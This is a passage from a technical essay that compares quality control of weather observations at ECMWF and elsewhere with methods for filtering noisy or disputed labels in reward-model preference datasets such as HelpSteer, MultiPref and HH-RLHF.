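The adaptive version still made mistakes. It rightly rejected a ship's report of 879.8 hPa near the storm's centre, but it also wrongly rejected a reading of 971.3 hPa from a station on the French coast, where the forecast was 983.6. The same station reported 976.8 hPa an hour later and 982.8 an hour after that, consistent with a storm moving quickly inland. Because the system treated all readings within six hours as simultaneous, the higher later readings made the first one look wrong. Early that morning it had also rejected seven ship reports, all probably accurate, that showed pressure dropping by about 10 hPa within a few hours.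 Nearby buoys reported a wind change consistent with a developing storm, but the check compared pressures only with other pressures.

Rejection explains much less for Lothar. The lowest reading was 962.4 hPa and the lowest pressure in ERA-Interim was 978.0, a gap of 15.6 hPa. ERA-Interim had rejected the lowest readings for this storm too, but the better quality control in the Huber version, run on the same grid, lowered the minimum only to 976.9, closing 1.1 hPa of the gap. Halving the grid spacing from roughly 80 km to 40 km lowered it to 974.3, which closed another 2.6 hPa and left 11.9.

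Much of the remainder is probably representativeness error, because a coarse grid cannot represent a low that small and deep. Missing data may also have contributed. Reale and Riishojgaard (2003), in *Analysis and Forecast of Two Storms Characterized by Extreme Deepening Rates*, found that a later NASA system was about 20 hPa off for Lothar and showed a broad trough instead of a closed low. They point to the lack of observations at middle altitudes over the Atlantic, which the storm crossed at about 100 km/h. Adding satellite wind data improved the analysis slightly.

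In the third case, in early June 2008, five-day forecasts of the pressure pattern over Europe failed badly at several centres. The correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions, which is the usual score, fell below zero. At ECMWF, Tavolato and Isaksen traced the failure to radiosonde and aircraft data from about 12 km above North America, most of which the background check had rejected. Many of the rejected readings were only just outside the limit. When the Huber version used all the data, the five-day forecast improved drastically.

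### What the wider limits changed

The table compares ECMWF's old system, which had a limit of about 5 standard deviations, with the Huber system, which had a limit of about 15, over the same six and a half weeks in late 2008. "Low weight" means less than a quarter of full weight.

| Observation | Rejected, old | Rejected, new | Low weight, old | Low weight, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship pressure | 0.94% | 0.17% | 0.97% | 2.56% |
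| Drifting-buoy wind | 4.05% | 0.77% | 1.56% | 6.63% |
| Aircraft temperature near the ground | 0.40% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 1.77% |
| Radiosonde temperature, stratosphere | 0.96% | 0.04% | 2.03% | 0.15% |

The new system treated a larger share of the data as suspect than the old one did, except for stratospheric temperatures. For ship pressures, the share of readings that were rejected or given low weight rose from 1.9% to 2.7%. But most of these readings now had some effect on the analysis.

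The average benefit was small. In a three-month trial in 2008, forecasts improved slightly over Europe and the rest of the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, and scores for the Southern Hemisphere did not change. A large effect would have been surprising because the change affects so few data. For example, the wider limit readmitted about 450 land-station pressure readings a day worldwide. Tavolato and Isaksen chose case studies where they expected the greatest difference, so the cases show how much a wrong rejection can harm a forecast but not how often wrong rejections happen.

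ECMWF has kept the wide limits. According to its current documentation, the software flags a land station's reading if it is more than 3 standard deviations from the forecast, but rejects it only if it is at least 18 standard deviations away.

Accepting correct readings can also do harm, as it did with hurricanes. At first the wider limits improved hurricane analyses too. Those of Ike and Bill became deeper and more accurate with more data from dropsondes, instrument packages that take measurements as they fall from an aircraft through a storm. But by 2015 ECMWF's forecasts contained sharper and more realistic hurricanes, so a small error in a storm's position could produce a very large innovation. *On the initialization of Tropical Cyclones* (Bonavita, Dahoui and colleagues, 2017) reports wind innovations of up to 70 m/s in Hurricane Joaquin. For dropsondes, the check rejected only innovations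 more than ten times the expected size, so these winds entered the analysis, and in some of ECMWF's parallel assimilations the calculation failed.

In Hurricane Matthew in 2016, the wind carried one dropsonde roughly a quarter of the way around the eye as it fell, about 12 km from the centre. The software assumed that it had fallen straight down, so it compared the readings with the forecast for the wrong place. Winds circle the eye, so a quarter turn changes their direction by about 90 degrees, and two 60 m/s winds at right angles differ by about 85 m/s. The actual innovations were between 60 and 95 m/s. Innovations of this size could therefore arise even if the instrument and the forecast were both accurate. The analysis distorted the hurricane's temperature structure, and the next forecast took three to six hours to restore it.

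Excluding the dropsondes near the centre stopped the numerical failures but left the storms too weak. Bonavita and colleagues tried numerous other rejection limits, and none worked consistently. Part of the trouble was that ECMWF's Huber weights did not apply in the first round of the calculation, which makes the largest changes. (They now apply in every round.)

In July 2017 ECMWF introduced a different rule for these winds. If an innovation is larger than expected, the system raises the assumed observation error until the two match. The change to the analysis then becomes

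change = background variance ÷ innovation

For dropsondes, ECMWF went back to a rule under which the readings furthest from the forecast have the least effect on the analysis. In the earlier example, an innovation of 2 moves the analysis by 1.5, but an innovation of 9 moves it by only 0.33.

### The Antarctic station that pulled the analysis

While developing the Huber scheme, Tavolato and Isaksen had the opposite problem: the system accepted wrong observations. These observations came from the isolated Antarctic station with the constant 18 hPa bias, probably caused by the system having the wrong altitude for the station. The test covered December 1999, and for its first week even the relaxed background check rejected nearly all the station's reports. On 26 December the innovations happened to shrink a little, and some of the reports narrowly passed.

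The assimilation treated the errors in these hourly reports as independent, although the same error recurred each hour. In the running example, if quality control cuts an observation's weight to a tenth, its share in the weighted average falls from 0.75 to 0.23. But twelve such observations that agree have a combined share of 0.78, slightly more than one observation at full weight.

The analysis moved towards the station, and the next forecast started from that analysis. The innovations became smaller, so the system treated the station's next reports as more credible and gave them more weight. After four more cycles, the background had moved about 8 hPa towards the wrong value.

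ECMWF's program for correcting station biases handled errors of up to 15 hPa, and by mistake nobody raised that limit when the background check was relaxed. The old check would have kept a station with an error of 18 hPa out of the analysis. Under the relaxed check, the program started correcting such a station only after the background had moved toward the station's faulty readings. Because the program measured the bias against that background, it subtracted only 9 hPa. The corrected readings agreed with the forecast, and the analysis stayed about 9 hPa wrong for the rest of the experiment.

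When Tavolato and Isaksen raised the program's limit to 25 hPa, it subtracted 17 hPa early on and the problem disappeared. They had noticed the problem only because they had a control analysis to compare with. From the innovations alone, the station would have seemed reliable, because its readings and the forecast had come to agree almost perfectly. In 2014, a biased station on an isolated Pacific island similarly affected the analysis when ECMWF was testing a reconstruction of twentieth-century weather.

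Similarly, a reward model can learn a bias that many raters share. It then assigns positive margins to the bad labels that reflect this bias, so a check for negative margins won't reject them.

### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

The best-known story about rejected outliers, that of the ozone hole, is less favourable to NASA than the historical record. In the popular version, NASA's software discarded low ozone readings over Antarctica as errors, and nobody at NASA noticed until British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985.

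The software did flag the readings. It calculated total ozone from the ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back to the satellite, using standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the 21 profiles in use covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead. The software could not reliably process data far outside this range, so it marked them as doubtful. The lower cut-off was 180 units, according to Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*. In effect this was a range check, with limits that reflected what earlier instruments had measured.

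The software kept the data it flagged, and people did look at the flags. Processing ran about nine months late, so NASA reached the October 1983 readings only in June 1984 (August, in Gavin's account). Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, write that the team found the problem within hours and soon ruled out a failing instrument. By December 1984 the team was confident enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August. But Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, said in an interview that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody had been told. A reader quotes the interview below Gavin's article. The conference summary, which the article reproduces, supports NASA's claim to have known before the British paper appeared, but it doesn't show how quickly people noticed the flags.

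Poor communication caused part of the delay. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low values at the British station. The letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite instruments, and NASA had not yet processed the data anyway.

The rest of the delay came from NASA's team taking the sensible precaution of comparing the satellite's readings with those from the South Pole ground station, which had long been reliable. The station reported about 300 units, a normal value and nearly twice the satellite's, so the team reasonably doubted the unfamiliar satellite reading. But the station's figures were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The team could not tell which measurement was at fault until October 1984, when the station sent new data that agreed with the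 satellite. The station's scientists withdrew the incorrect figures in 1986.

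## How preference data are screened for bad labels and unreliable raters

Developers of reward models can screen preference data by choosing who labels, comparing the labels that several raters gave to one pair, comparing a label with a reward model's scores, and reducing the weight of a doubtful label during training. The counterparts at weather centres are, in order, the station blacklist, the neighbour check, the background check and variational quality control. But a preference label carries much less information than a thermometer reading. A broken thermometer may be 30 degrees off, which is suspicious in itself, whereas a careless rater can only pick the worse of two responses, and careful raters often do the same when the responses are close in quality.

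### Choosing the raters

The most direct way to test raters is to compare their work with a standard the developers trust. NVIDIA did something close to this for HelpSteer, a dataset it released in 2023. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that applicants took a training course and completed preliminary assignments, and that only those who passed could join. This kind of test excludes raters rather than individual labels. It relies on the markers having the right answers and on raters staying as careful after they pass.

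For the later dataset that Wang and colleagues describe, more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions compared pairs of responses. Raters were screened for knowledge before they labelled anything. Those rating science questions needed a relevant degree, those rating code needed experience as software engineers, and those rating other languages had to be fluent in them.

Developers can also compare raters with each other. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the annotation company removed the work of raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently had low agreement with others. Together with other checks, this excluded about half of the annotations.

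Agreement rates can identify careless raters only after they have labelled a fair number of shared pairs. Suppose careful raters each pick the better response 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while someone who guesses will agree with either of them on 50%. Over 10 shared pairs, chance alone moves an agreement rate by about 16 percentage points, nearly as much as the 18-point gap between a careful rater and a guesser. Over 100 pairs, chance moves the rate by only about 5 points, so the guesser is easy to spot.

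The calculation fails if raters share habits. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company managed the raters for general, science and code questions, and another managed those for other languages. The first group mostly gave firm judgements, while the second gave many near-ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. Two raters with the same training may agree because they share a bias, just as two aircraft with the same sign error agree with each other.

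### Dropping pairs on which raters disagree

A second kind of screen keeps the raters but removes some of their labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The developers then processed the ratings as follows:

1. They removed the pair if any rater had said that neither response was valid.
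2. They kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the rest.
3. They removed the pair if those three still differed by more than 2.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. They did not train reward models on pairs that came out at 0.

The reasoning behind the third step is that large disagreement suggests a task that is too subjective, or raters who overlooked something important. (Whether such disagreement is an error at all is a separate question.)

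After this processing, agreement looks excellent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 in the version that penalizes large disagreements most. For HelpSteer2, which also kept the three closest of up to five ratings, kappa for helpfulness was 0.71. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a kappa of only 0.39 for HelpSteer2 pairs with three to five raters each. The last two figures are not strictly comparable, because 0.71 is for ratings of single responses and 0.39 is for the difference between two responses, which is noisier.

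High agreement is partly a product of the filter, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If every rater picked one of the six ratings at random, 28% of pairs would still pass the third step with three raters, and 67% would pass with four. With five raters, every pair would pass, because at least three ratings must favour the same response and ratings on the same side of the scale never differ by more than 2. Quality control similarly helped make ECMWF's radiosonde temperatures look nearly Gaussian.

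Keeping only the three ratings closest to one another can also reverse a label. For example, if two raters give 3 and three give −1, the average of all five is 0.6, which slightly favours the second response. The filter discards the two stronger ratings, keeps the three ratings of −1, and records that the first response is better.

Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model scores the better response higher. Both results were about 10 percentage points above the previous best. The gain reflects the new prompts, specialist raters and filter together, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

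### Dropping pairs that a reward model contradicts

Many public datasets have only one label per pair, so developers can't compare raters' labels for the same pair. They can instead score both responses with a reward model and treat a negative margin, where the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, as a warning that the label may be wrong. This is the nearest equivalent of the background check in weather data assimilation.

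*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) applied this check to five public datasets used for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In four of the five, an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. It agreed more often with the labels in the fifth, which contains only code, possibly because faults in code are easier to recognize.

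Some of the other 20–30% of labels are correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who make no mistakes still choose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time when a pair's true margin is 1. Dropping every contradicted pair is like running a background check with a limit of zero instead of 5 standard deviations, and can reject almost half of the correct labels on a close pair.

Removing minority labels makes the remaining labels look too certain. Suppose 100 careful raters compare two responses with a true margin of 1, and 73 choose A. If a filter drops the 27 labels for B, the data contain 73 votes for A and none for B. The training loss then keeps falling as the predicted margin grows, so the reward model learns to be certain that A is better, even though more than a quarter of the raters chose B.

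Djuhera and colleagues built a new training set with this filter and several others. They kept a pair if the prompt was well written and not very easy, the reward model agreed with the label, and the preferred response scored above a cut-off for its dataset. They also removed duplicates. The new set had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, a Llama model trained on the new set scored 54.2, against 54.0 for one trained on TuluDPO. The model trained on the new set did worse on following instructions, mathematics problems and code.

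One reason was that the filters had changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information made up 49% of TuluDPO but only 29% of the new set. Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then relaxed the requirement on prompt quality to add 3,000 pairs for following instructions. The final set was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and the Llama model's average rose to 56.0. A Qwen model scored 62.1 with the final set and 59.6 with TuluDPO. None of the filters was sufficient when tested alone. Most of the Llama model's gain came from restoring some of the pairs that the first version had excluded.

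Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the margin more directly in *SAFER*. They removed between 2% and 10% of about 102,000 safety-related pairs, trained new reward models on the rest, and measured how often these preferred the safe response. With a small Llama model, safety scores were between 92.2 and 93.0 after removing pairs by margin, between 91.2 and 93.0 after removing the same number at random, and 92.3 with all the data. Choosing which pairs to remove by margin was therefore little better than choosing at random.

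Shi and colleagues got better results with a different signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to pick out 32 features related to safety, then dropped the pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe by those features. The small model's score peaked at 94.2 when they removed 4% of the data. They attribute the lack of further gain from removing more to the loss of rare but informative borderline cases. Tight background checks did similar harm in Sakov and Sandery's simplified atmospheric model.

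A contradiction can also serve as a reason to look again. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. People labelled a trusted set, with search engines and other tools to check facts. They could consult language models but not leave the decision to them.
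2. A reward model, trained on a larger set that language models had labelled, predicted the trusted labels.
3. Where it was wrong or unsure, software retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool, eight for each wrong prediction and fewer as confidence in the right answer rose.
4. Several language models relabelled those pairs, using similar examples with human labels as a guide.

As in the adaptive neighbour check of Dee and colleagues, the first comparison only flags data as suspect, and other evidence determines whether they are wrong. With preference data, that evidence comes from people, so it can be used to correct the reward model as well as the data.

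The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. A pair stayed in without relabelling if the best reward model from the first stage was confident enough in the recorded label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, helped select pairs by consistency. This automated screening saves a great deal of work, but it gives the least scrutiny to wrong labels that the reward model has learned to predict.

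The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork model of about the same size averaged 69.1, and the best previous open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues conclude from further experiments that both careful selection and the amount of data contributed to this gain.

### How hard one wrong label can pull

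Before changing the training loss to resist bad labels, it is worth asking how much harm one label can do under the ordinary loss. The Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). Its slope, ignoring the sign, is

influence = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the influence is never more than 1. At a margin of −3 it is 0.95, and at −8 it is almost exactly 1. The loss grows in a nearly straight line at large negative margins, as the Huber norm does beyond its transition point. Reward modelling therefore starts with the protection that ECMWF added in 2009, and no single label can have the runaway pull of an outlier under a Gaussian error model.

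The limit applies to the pull on the margin, but how much the reward model changes also depends on how strongly its parameters affect that margin. An unusual response can therefore still have an unusually large effect.

A developer can go further and allow for reversed labels. Let ε be the label-flip rate, the assumed share of labels that errors have reversed. A recorded label can arise in two ways: the rater's true preference matches it and no flip occurred, or the true preference was the opposite and a flip did occur. The loss becomes

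loss = −log[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a particular label is a flip:

P(flip | label) = ε × (1 − p) ÷ [(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

This has the same form as the gross-error probability for weather observations. The flip rate takes the place of the prior fault rate, and p takes the place of the Gaussian density. At large negative margins 1 − p is close to 1, so it behaves like the flat density. The influence under the new loss is the probability that the label is correct, minus p. With a flip rate of 3%, the results are:

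| Margin | Probability of a flip | Influence, ordinary loss | Influence, loss that allows for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| −3 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| −5 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| −8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

As the margin decreases, influence under the new loss rises to a maximum of 0.70 at a margin of about −1.7 and then falls towards zero, as it does under the Gaussian-plus-flat model. The new loss levels off at about 3.5, while the ordinary loss reaches 8 at a margin of −8 and keeps rising.

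The table also gives little reason to reverse a suspect label rather than drop it. At a margin of −5 the label is probably flipped, but reversing it would change the margin to 5, where the influence is only 0.007, so training would hardly differ from training without the pair. At a margin of −1 the reversed label would have a noticeable influence of 0.27, but the original label has a 92% chance of being correct.

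Label smoothing, a simpler and common technique, replaces the target probability of 1 with something like 0.97, so a label's influence becomes 0.97 − p. At a margin of −8, this is still about 0.97. Smoothing therefore discourages extreme confidence in labels that already match the model's predictions, but it barely reduces the influence of labels that strongly conflict with them.

These probabilities are accurate only if the margins are the right size. Suppose overtraining has doubled every score, so a margin that should be −2.5 appears as −5. The calculated probability of a flip rises from 0.27 to 0.82, although the label is the same. An assimilation system has the same problem when its assumed background errors are too small.

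### Reducing the weight of suspect labels during training

The flip rate need not be the same for everyone. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability for each rater while the language model trains. Their method repeats three steps:

1. From the rater's reliability and the model's current margin, it calculates the probability that each label is correct.
2. It trains the model on both possible labels for the pair and weights each by its probability.
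3. It updates the rater's reliability towards the average probability that their labels are correct.

The first step is to do the flip calculation with each rater's own flip rate. At a margin of −3, a label has a 38% chance of being a flip if the rater is 97% reliable, 69% if the rater is 90% reliable, and 90% if the rater is 70% reliable. The method thus uses a rater's record the way a weather centre uses a station's.

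With DPO's loss, a label that is almost certainly wrong loses its influence in the second step but does not turn training towards the opposite preference. The net pull is the probability that the label is correct minus p, as in the table, and it stays positive as long as the rater's reliability is above one half. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the effect for this loss when they write that the step turns training towards the opposite preference.

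Cao and colleagues tested the method on public data without adding noise. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares a model's answers with reference answers. For a Mistral model trained with DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. Gains were smaller in most other combinations of model and training method, and label smoothing did better in a few.

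The 7-point gain depends on the initial reliability, which was set to 0.9. With initial values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, only 2 to 3 points better than ordinary DPO. Since the main experiments used the best setting, the 7-point gain is probably an overestimate.

These data did not record who gave each label, so the method treated all labels as coming from one rater. MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters, is a better test of the idea. The adjusted win rate there rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. Estimated reliability was near 1 for most raters and much lower for a minority.

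Some of the labels that the method scored as unlikely to be correct do look wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14, and nothing else. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number but continued with a series of invented problems, several with wrong answers. The rejected response gave the same number and a one-line explanation. The method estimated the probability that this label was correct at about 4%.

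Another method from 2026 resembles the neighbour check more than the background check. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, work with labels for single responses, good or bad, instead of pairs. The cost of matching a labelled response i with the model's prediction for response j is

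cost = (distance between the meanings of i and j)² + (mismatch between the label of i and the prediction for j)

where distance in meaning comes from a language model's internal representation of the texts. The software finds the cheapest matching but leaves a set fraction of the labels unmatched, and unmatched labels do not affect that training step. Suppose nine of ten similar responses have the label "good" and one has the label "bad". If the model has learned to predict "good" for all ten, the odd label has no cheap match nearby and is likely to be left out.

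To test this, Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels in three public datasets and left the test labels unchanged. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.066 with the best competing method and 0.063 with theirs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the errors were 0.089, 0.062 and 0.057 in the same order. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels unmatched, as a version that did this without considering the distance between meanings reached 0.065 on HelpSteer.

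The method must be given the fraction of labels to leave out, and it works best when this fraction is near the true error rate. Pan and colleagues estimated the rate with Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely labelling errors. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The highest figures are implausible as error rates, because a dataset with 48% of its two-way labels reversed at random would be almost useless. More likely, the program flags labels it cannot predict, for whatever reason.

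If the flip rate is set at 3%, a label's margin must be below −3.5 before a flip becomes the more likely explanation. At 30%, a margin of −0.85 is enough, and the method would discount many ordinary close calls.

Changing the loss gives mixed results on data without added noise. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that no variant with a modified loss beat the original on average, though they caution that this may not hold for other models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), label smoothing raised one small model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 70.6 with 400,000 training pairs but lowered it from 64.5 to 61.1 with 40,000. Cao and colleagues found that Hölder-DPO, which uses a loss that removes the influence of extreme outliers, was slightly better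 than ordinary DPO on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama.

### Random flips and shared errors

To measure how well a method copes with bad labels, researchers need to know which labels are bad, and the easiest way is to create them. Pan and colleagues reversed labels at set rates, from 5% to 20%. Cao and colleagues added artificial noise to copies of a dataset and confirmed that their reliability estimates followed the true values. Reversing labels at random is convenient, but researchers who do so assume that bad labels are accidents.

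Randomly reversed labels are relatively harmless. Take a pair with a true margin of 2, for which 88% of raters choose the better response. If 20% of labels are reversed at random, 73% still favour that response, and the fitted margin shrinks to about 1. Even with 40% reversed, the fitted margin is 0.3 and has the right sign. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped and there are enough data, ordinary training ranks the responses correctly without any screening. Random flips still shrink the margins, and a flexible model can memorize the false details they introduce.

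Robust methods can help considerably with those problems. Duan and colleagues build each score from a small number of non-negative factors, which limits how much the model can memorize. At a noise rate of 40%, their reward model was up to 16.7% better than an ordinary one. But a method that handles random flips may not handle errors that follow a pattern. When Shi and colleagues reversed up to 5% of labels at random, safety scores hardly changed, but reversing the same number of selected labels did much more harm. Pan and colleagues note that their own method may fail when errors resemble the regular patterns of correct data.

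The limit on each label's influence does not limit the combined influence of many wrong labels. Suppose that in a large group of pairs the shorter response is better, but 90% of raters choose the longer one. Each wrong label has an influence of at most 1, but there are nine of them for every correct one, so ordinary training settles at a margin of 2.2 in favour of the longer response.

Allowing for flips makes this worse. With an assumed flip rate of 3%, the fitted margin rises to 2.5. The method treats labels that disagree with the majority as more likely to be flips, and here the majority is wrong, so it gives each correct label a 28% chance of being a flip and each wrong label a 0.25% chance. The Antarctic station's hourly reports moved ECMWF's background in a similar way.

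Estimating a separate reliability for each rater can magnify the mistake. Suppose a rater labels only pairs from this group and always chooses the shorter, better response, while the reward model keeps favoring the longer one by a margin of 2.5. If each update sets the rater's reliability to the average estimated probability that their labels are correct, a reliability that starts at 0.97 falls to 0.72 after one update, 0.17 after two and 0.02 after three. Cao and colleagues update more gradually, and a real rater would label other kinds of pairs too. Once the reliability falls below one half, the method treats the rater's labels as more likely reversed than not, and each correct label pushes the scores further in the wrong direction.

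## When disagreement between raters is not an error

Filtering out minority labels, or labels that differ from a reward model's predictions, assumes that one response is better and some raters missed it. But raters also disagree because they want different things from a response, and then both labels can be valid. Weather centres have a similar problem with accurate readings that their models cannot reproduce.

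### Sound data that a model cannot represent

Janjić, Bormann and colleagues (2018), in *On the representation error in data assimilation*, divide observation error into measurement error, which comes from the instrument, and representativeness error, which comes from comparing the reading with a simplified model and would remain even if the instrument were perfect. A flawless barometer at the centre of a strong tropical cyclone would typically read much lower than the forecast, because it measures pressure at a single point while the model uses averages over an area.

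The variances of the two parts add up. Suppose the observation variance of 1 in Lorenc's example consists of 0.25 for the instrument and 0.75 for representativeness. A perfect instrument would then lower the total only to 0.75. Averaging many readings may not help either, because representativeness errors can be biased and correlated (Waller, 2021). They also change with the weather, according to *Learning Data-driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (2026).

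The Alpine valley stations, which lie lower than the model's terrain, are a simple case. Tavolato and Isaksen describe a blacklist based on the height difference between station and model, so ECMWF can exclude these stations for a known reason without implying that their barometers are faulty. The exclusion is also reasonable because the analysis estimates the atmosphere at the model's resolution, which is too coarse to represent the pressure on a narrow valley floor, though a finer grid could.

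A reward model has a similar limit because it gives each response a single score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer because they want a quick fact, and 40% prefer a long one because they want to understand the subject. The best-fitting margin between their scores is 0.4, the same as for two answers that every rater finds nearly equal. A larger reward model would have the same problem unless it had a second output, such as the spread of opinion, or information about who is asking.

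*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Malaysian study, uses the date of Malaysia's independence to show how two different answers can both be right. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963, so a rater has a good reason to prefer either date. The comparison with valley stations does not extend to how the data should be treated, because a developer may well want the reward model to reflect the minority's view, whereas a weather centre has no use for valley pressures at its model's resolution.

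### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines why raters disagree in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters per pair scored each response from 1 to 5. The study includes HelpSteer2 pairs that the original release had left out because raters disagreed too much.

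A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read a sample of pairs on which raters disagreed and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

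| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
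| Refusals | Two different ways to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The table supports the weaker claim that most divided pairs contain something raters could reasonably disagree about. It has no category for careless labels. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which one rater may miss and another may notice but consider minor. Someone who reads two responses afterwards can often find a reason to prefer either one, whether or not a rater had that reason.

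The rate of disagreement alone cannot show whether raters made mistakes or have different tastes. If four raters each picked the better response 88% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 40% of pairs, ignoring ties. That is almost exactly the share in MultiPref, but real differences in taste could produce the same figure.

The Malaysian study has a similar difficulty. Three participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, and for 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses won a majority. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that picking one winner discards valid answers. However, participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence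 of shared points of view. The participants' written justifications are stronger evidence, because they gave coherent local, practical or cultural reasons for some of the responses that a single-winner rule would discard. With only 20 participants, the study can show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

### How reward models and model judges treat divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give the two responses in a divided pair similar scores, or at least a smaller gap than when raters agree. *Diverging Preferences* trained models on each dataset and tested this on 500 pairs held back from training. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings scored the responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed and 0.86 points apart when most raters saw a tie. When raters had significant preferences for opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to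 the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

The study also measured how well a small gap identifies a divided pair by comparing randomly chosen divided pairs with randomly chosen pairs on which raters agreed. An uninformative gap would be smaller for the divided pair half the time. For the models with a single score, it was smaller only 40% to 49% of the time. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

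Models that predicted a distribution did better. One estimated a mean and a variance for each response, and identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance model predicted individual labels as accurately as the ordinary models, so a reward model can learn something about where people disagree without getting worse at its main task. However, a detector that is right 65% of the time is a weak basis for decisions about single pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with soft labels, which record a vote of three to one as 0.75 instead of rounding it to a win.

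Language models that act as judges were just as decisive. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of pairs that divided raters and 73% of pairs on which they agreed, compared with 43% of pairs that most raters called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57% of divided pairs and 65% of agreed ones. When raters were divided over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

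A developer who uses a model judge in place of human raters would have trouble seeing this bias in the data. Four people might have split two against two on an example, but the dataset holds one confident label, and repeated runs of the same judge would mostly produce that label again.

### Where an error rate of 39% comes from

Some checks use a prior fault rate, an estimate of how common errors are. Lorenc uses 3% and 4% in his examples for weather data. Pan and colleagues give a figure about ten times as high, 39%, for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic.

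Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 labels, or about 39%. It compares each label with the prediction of a statistical model that did not train on that label, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts something else. This treats the model's prediction as the correct label. Pan and colleagues do not describe anyone rechecking the flagged labels.

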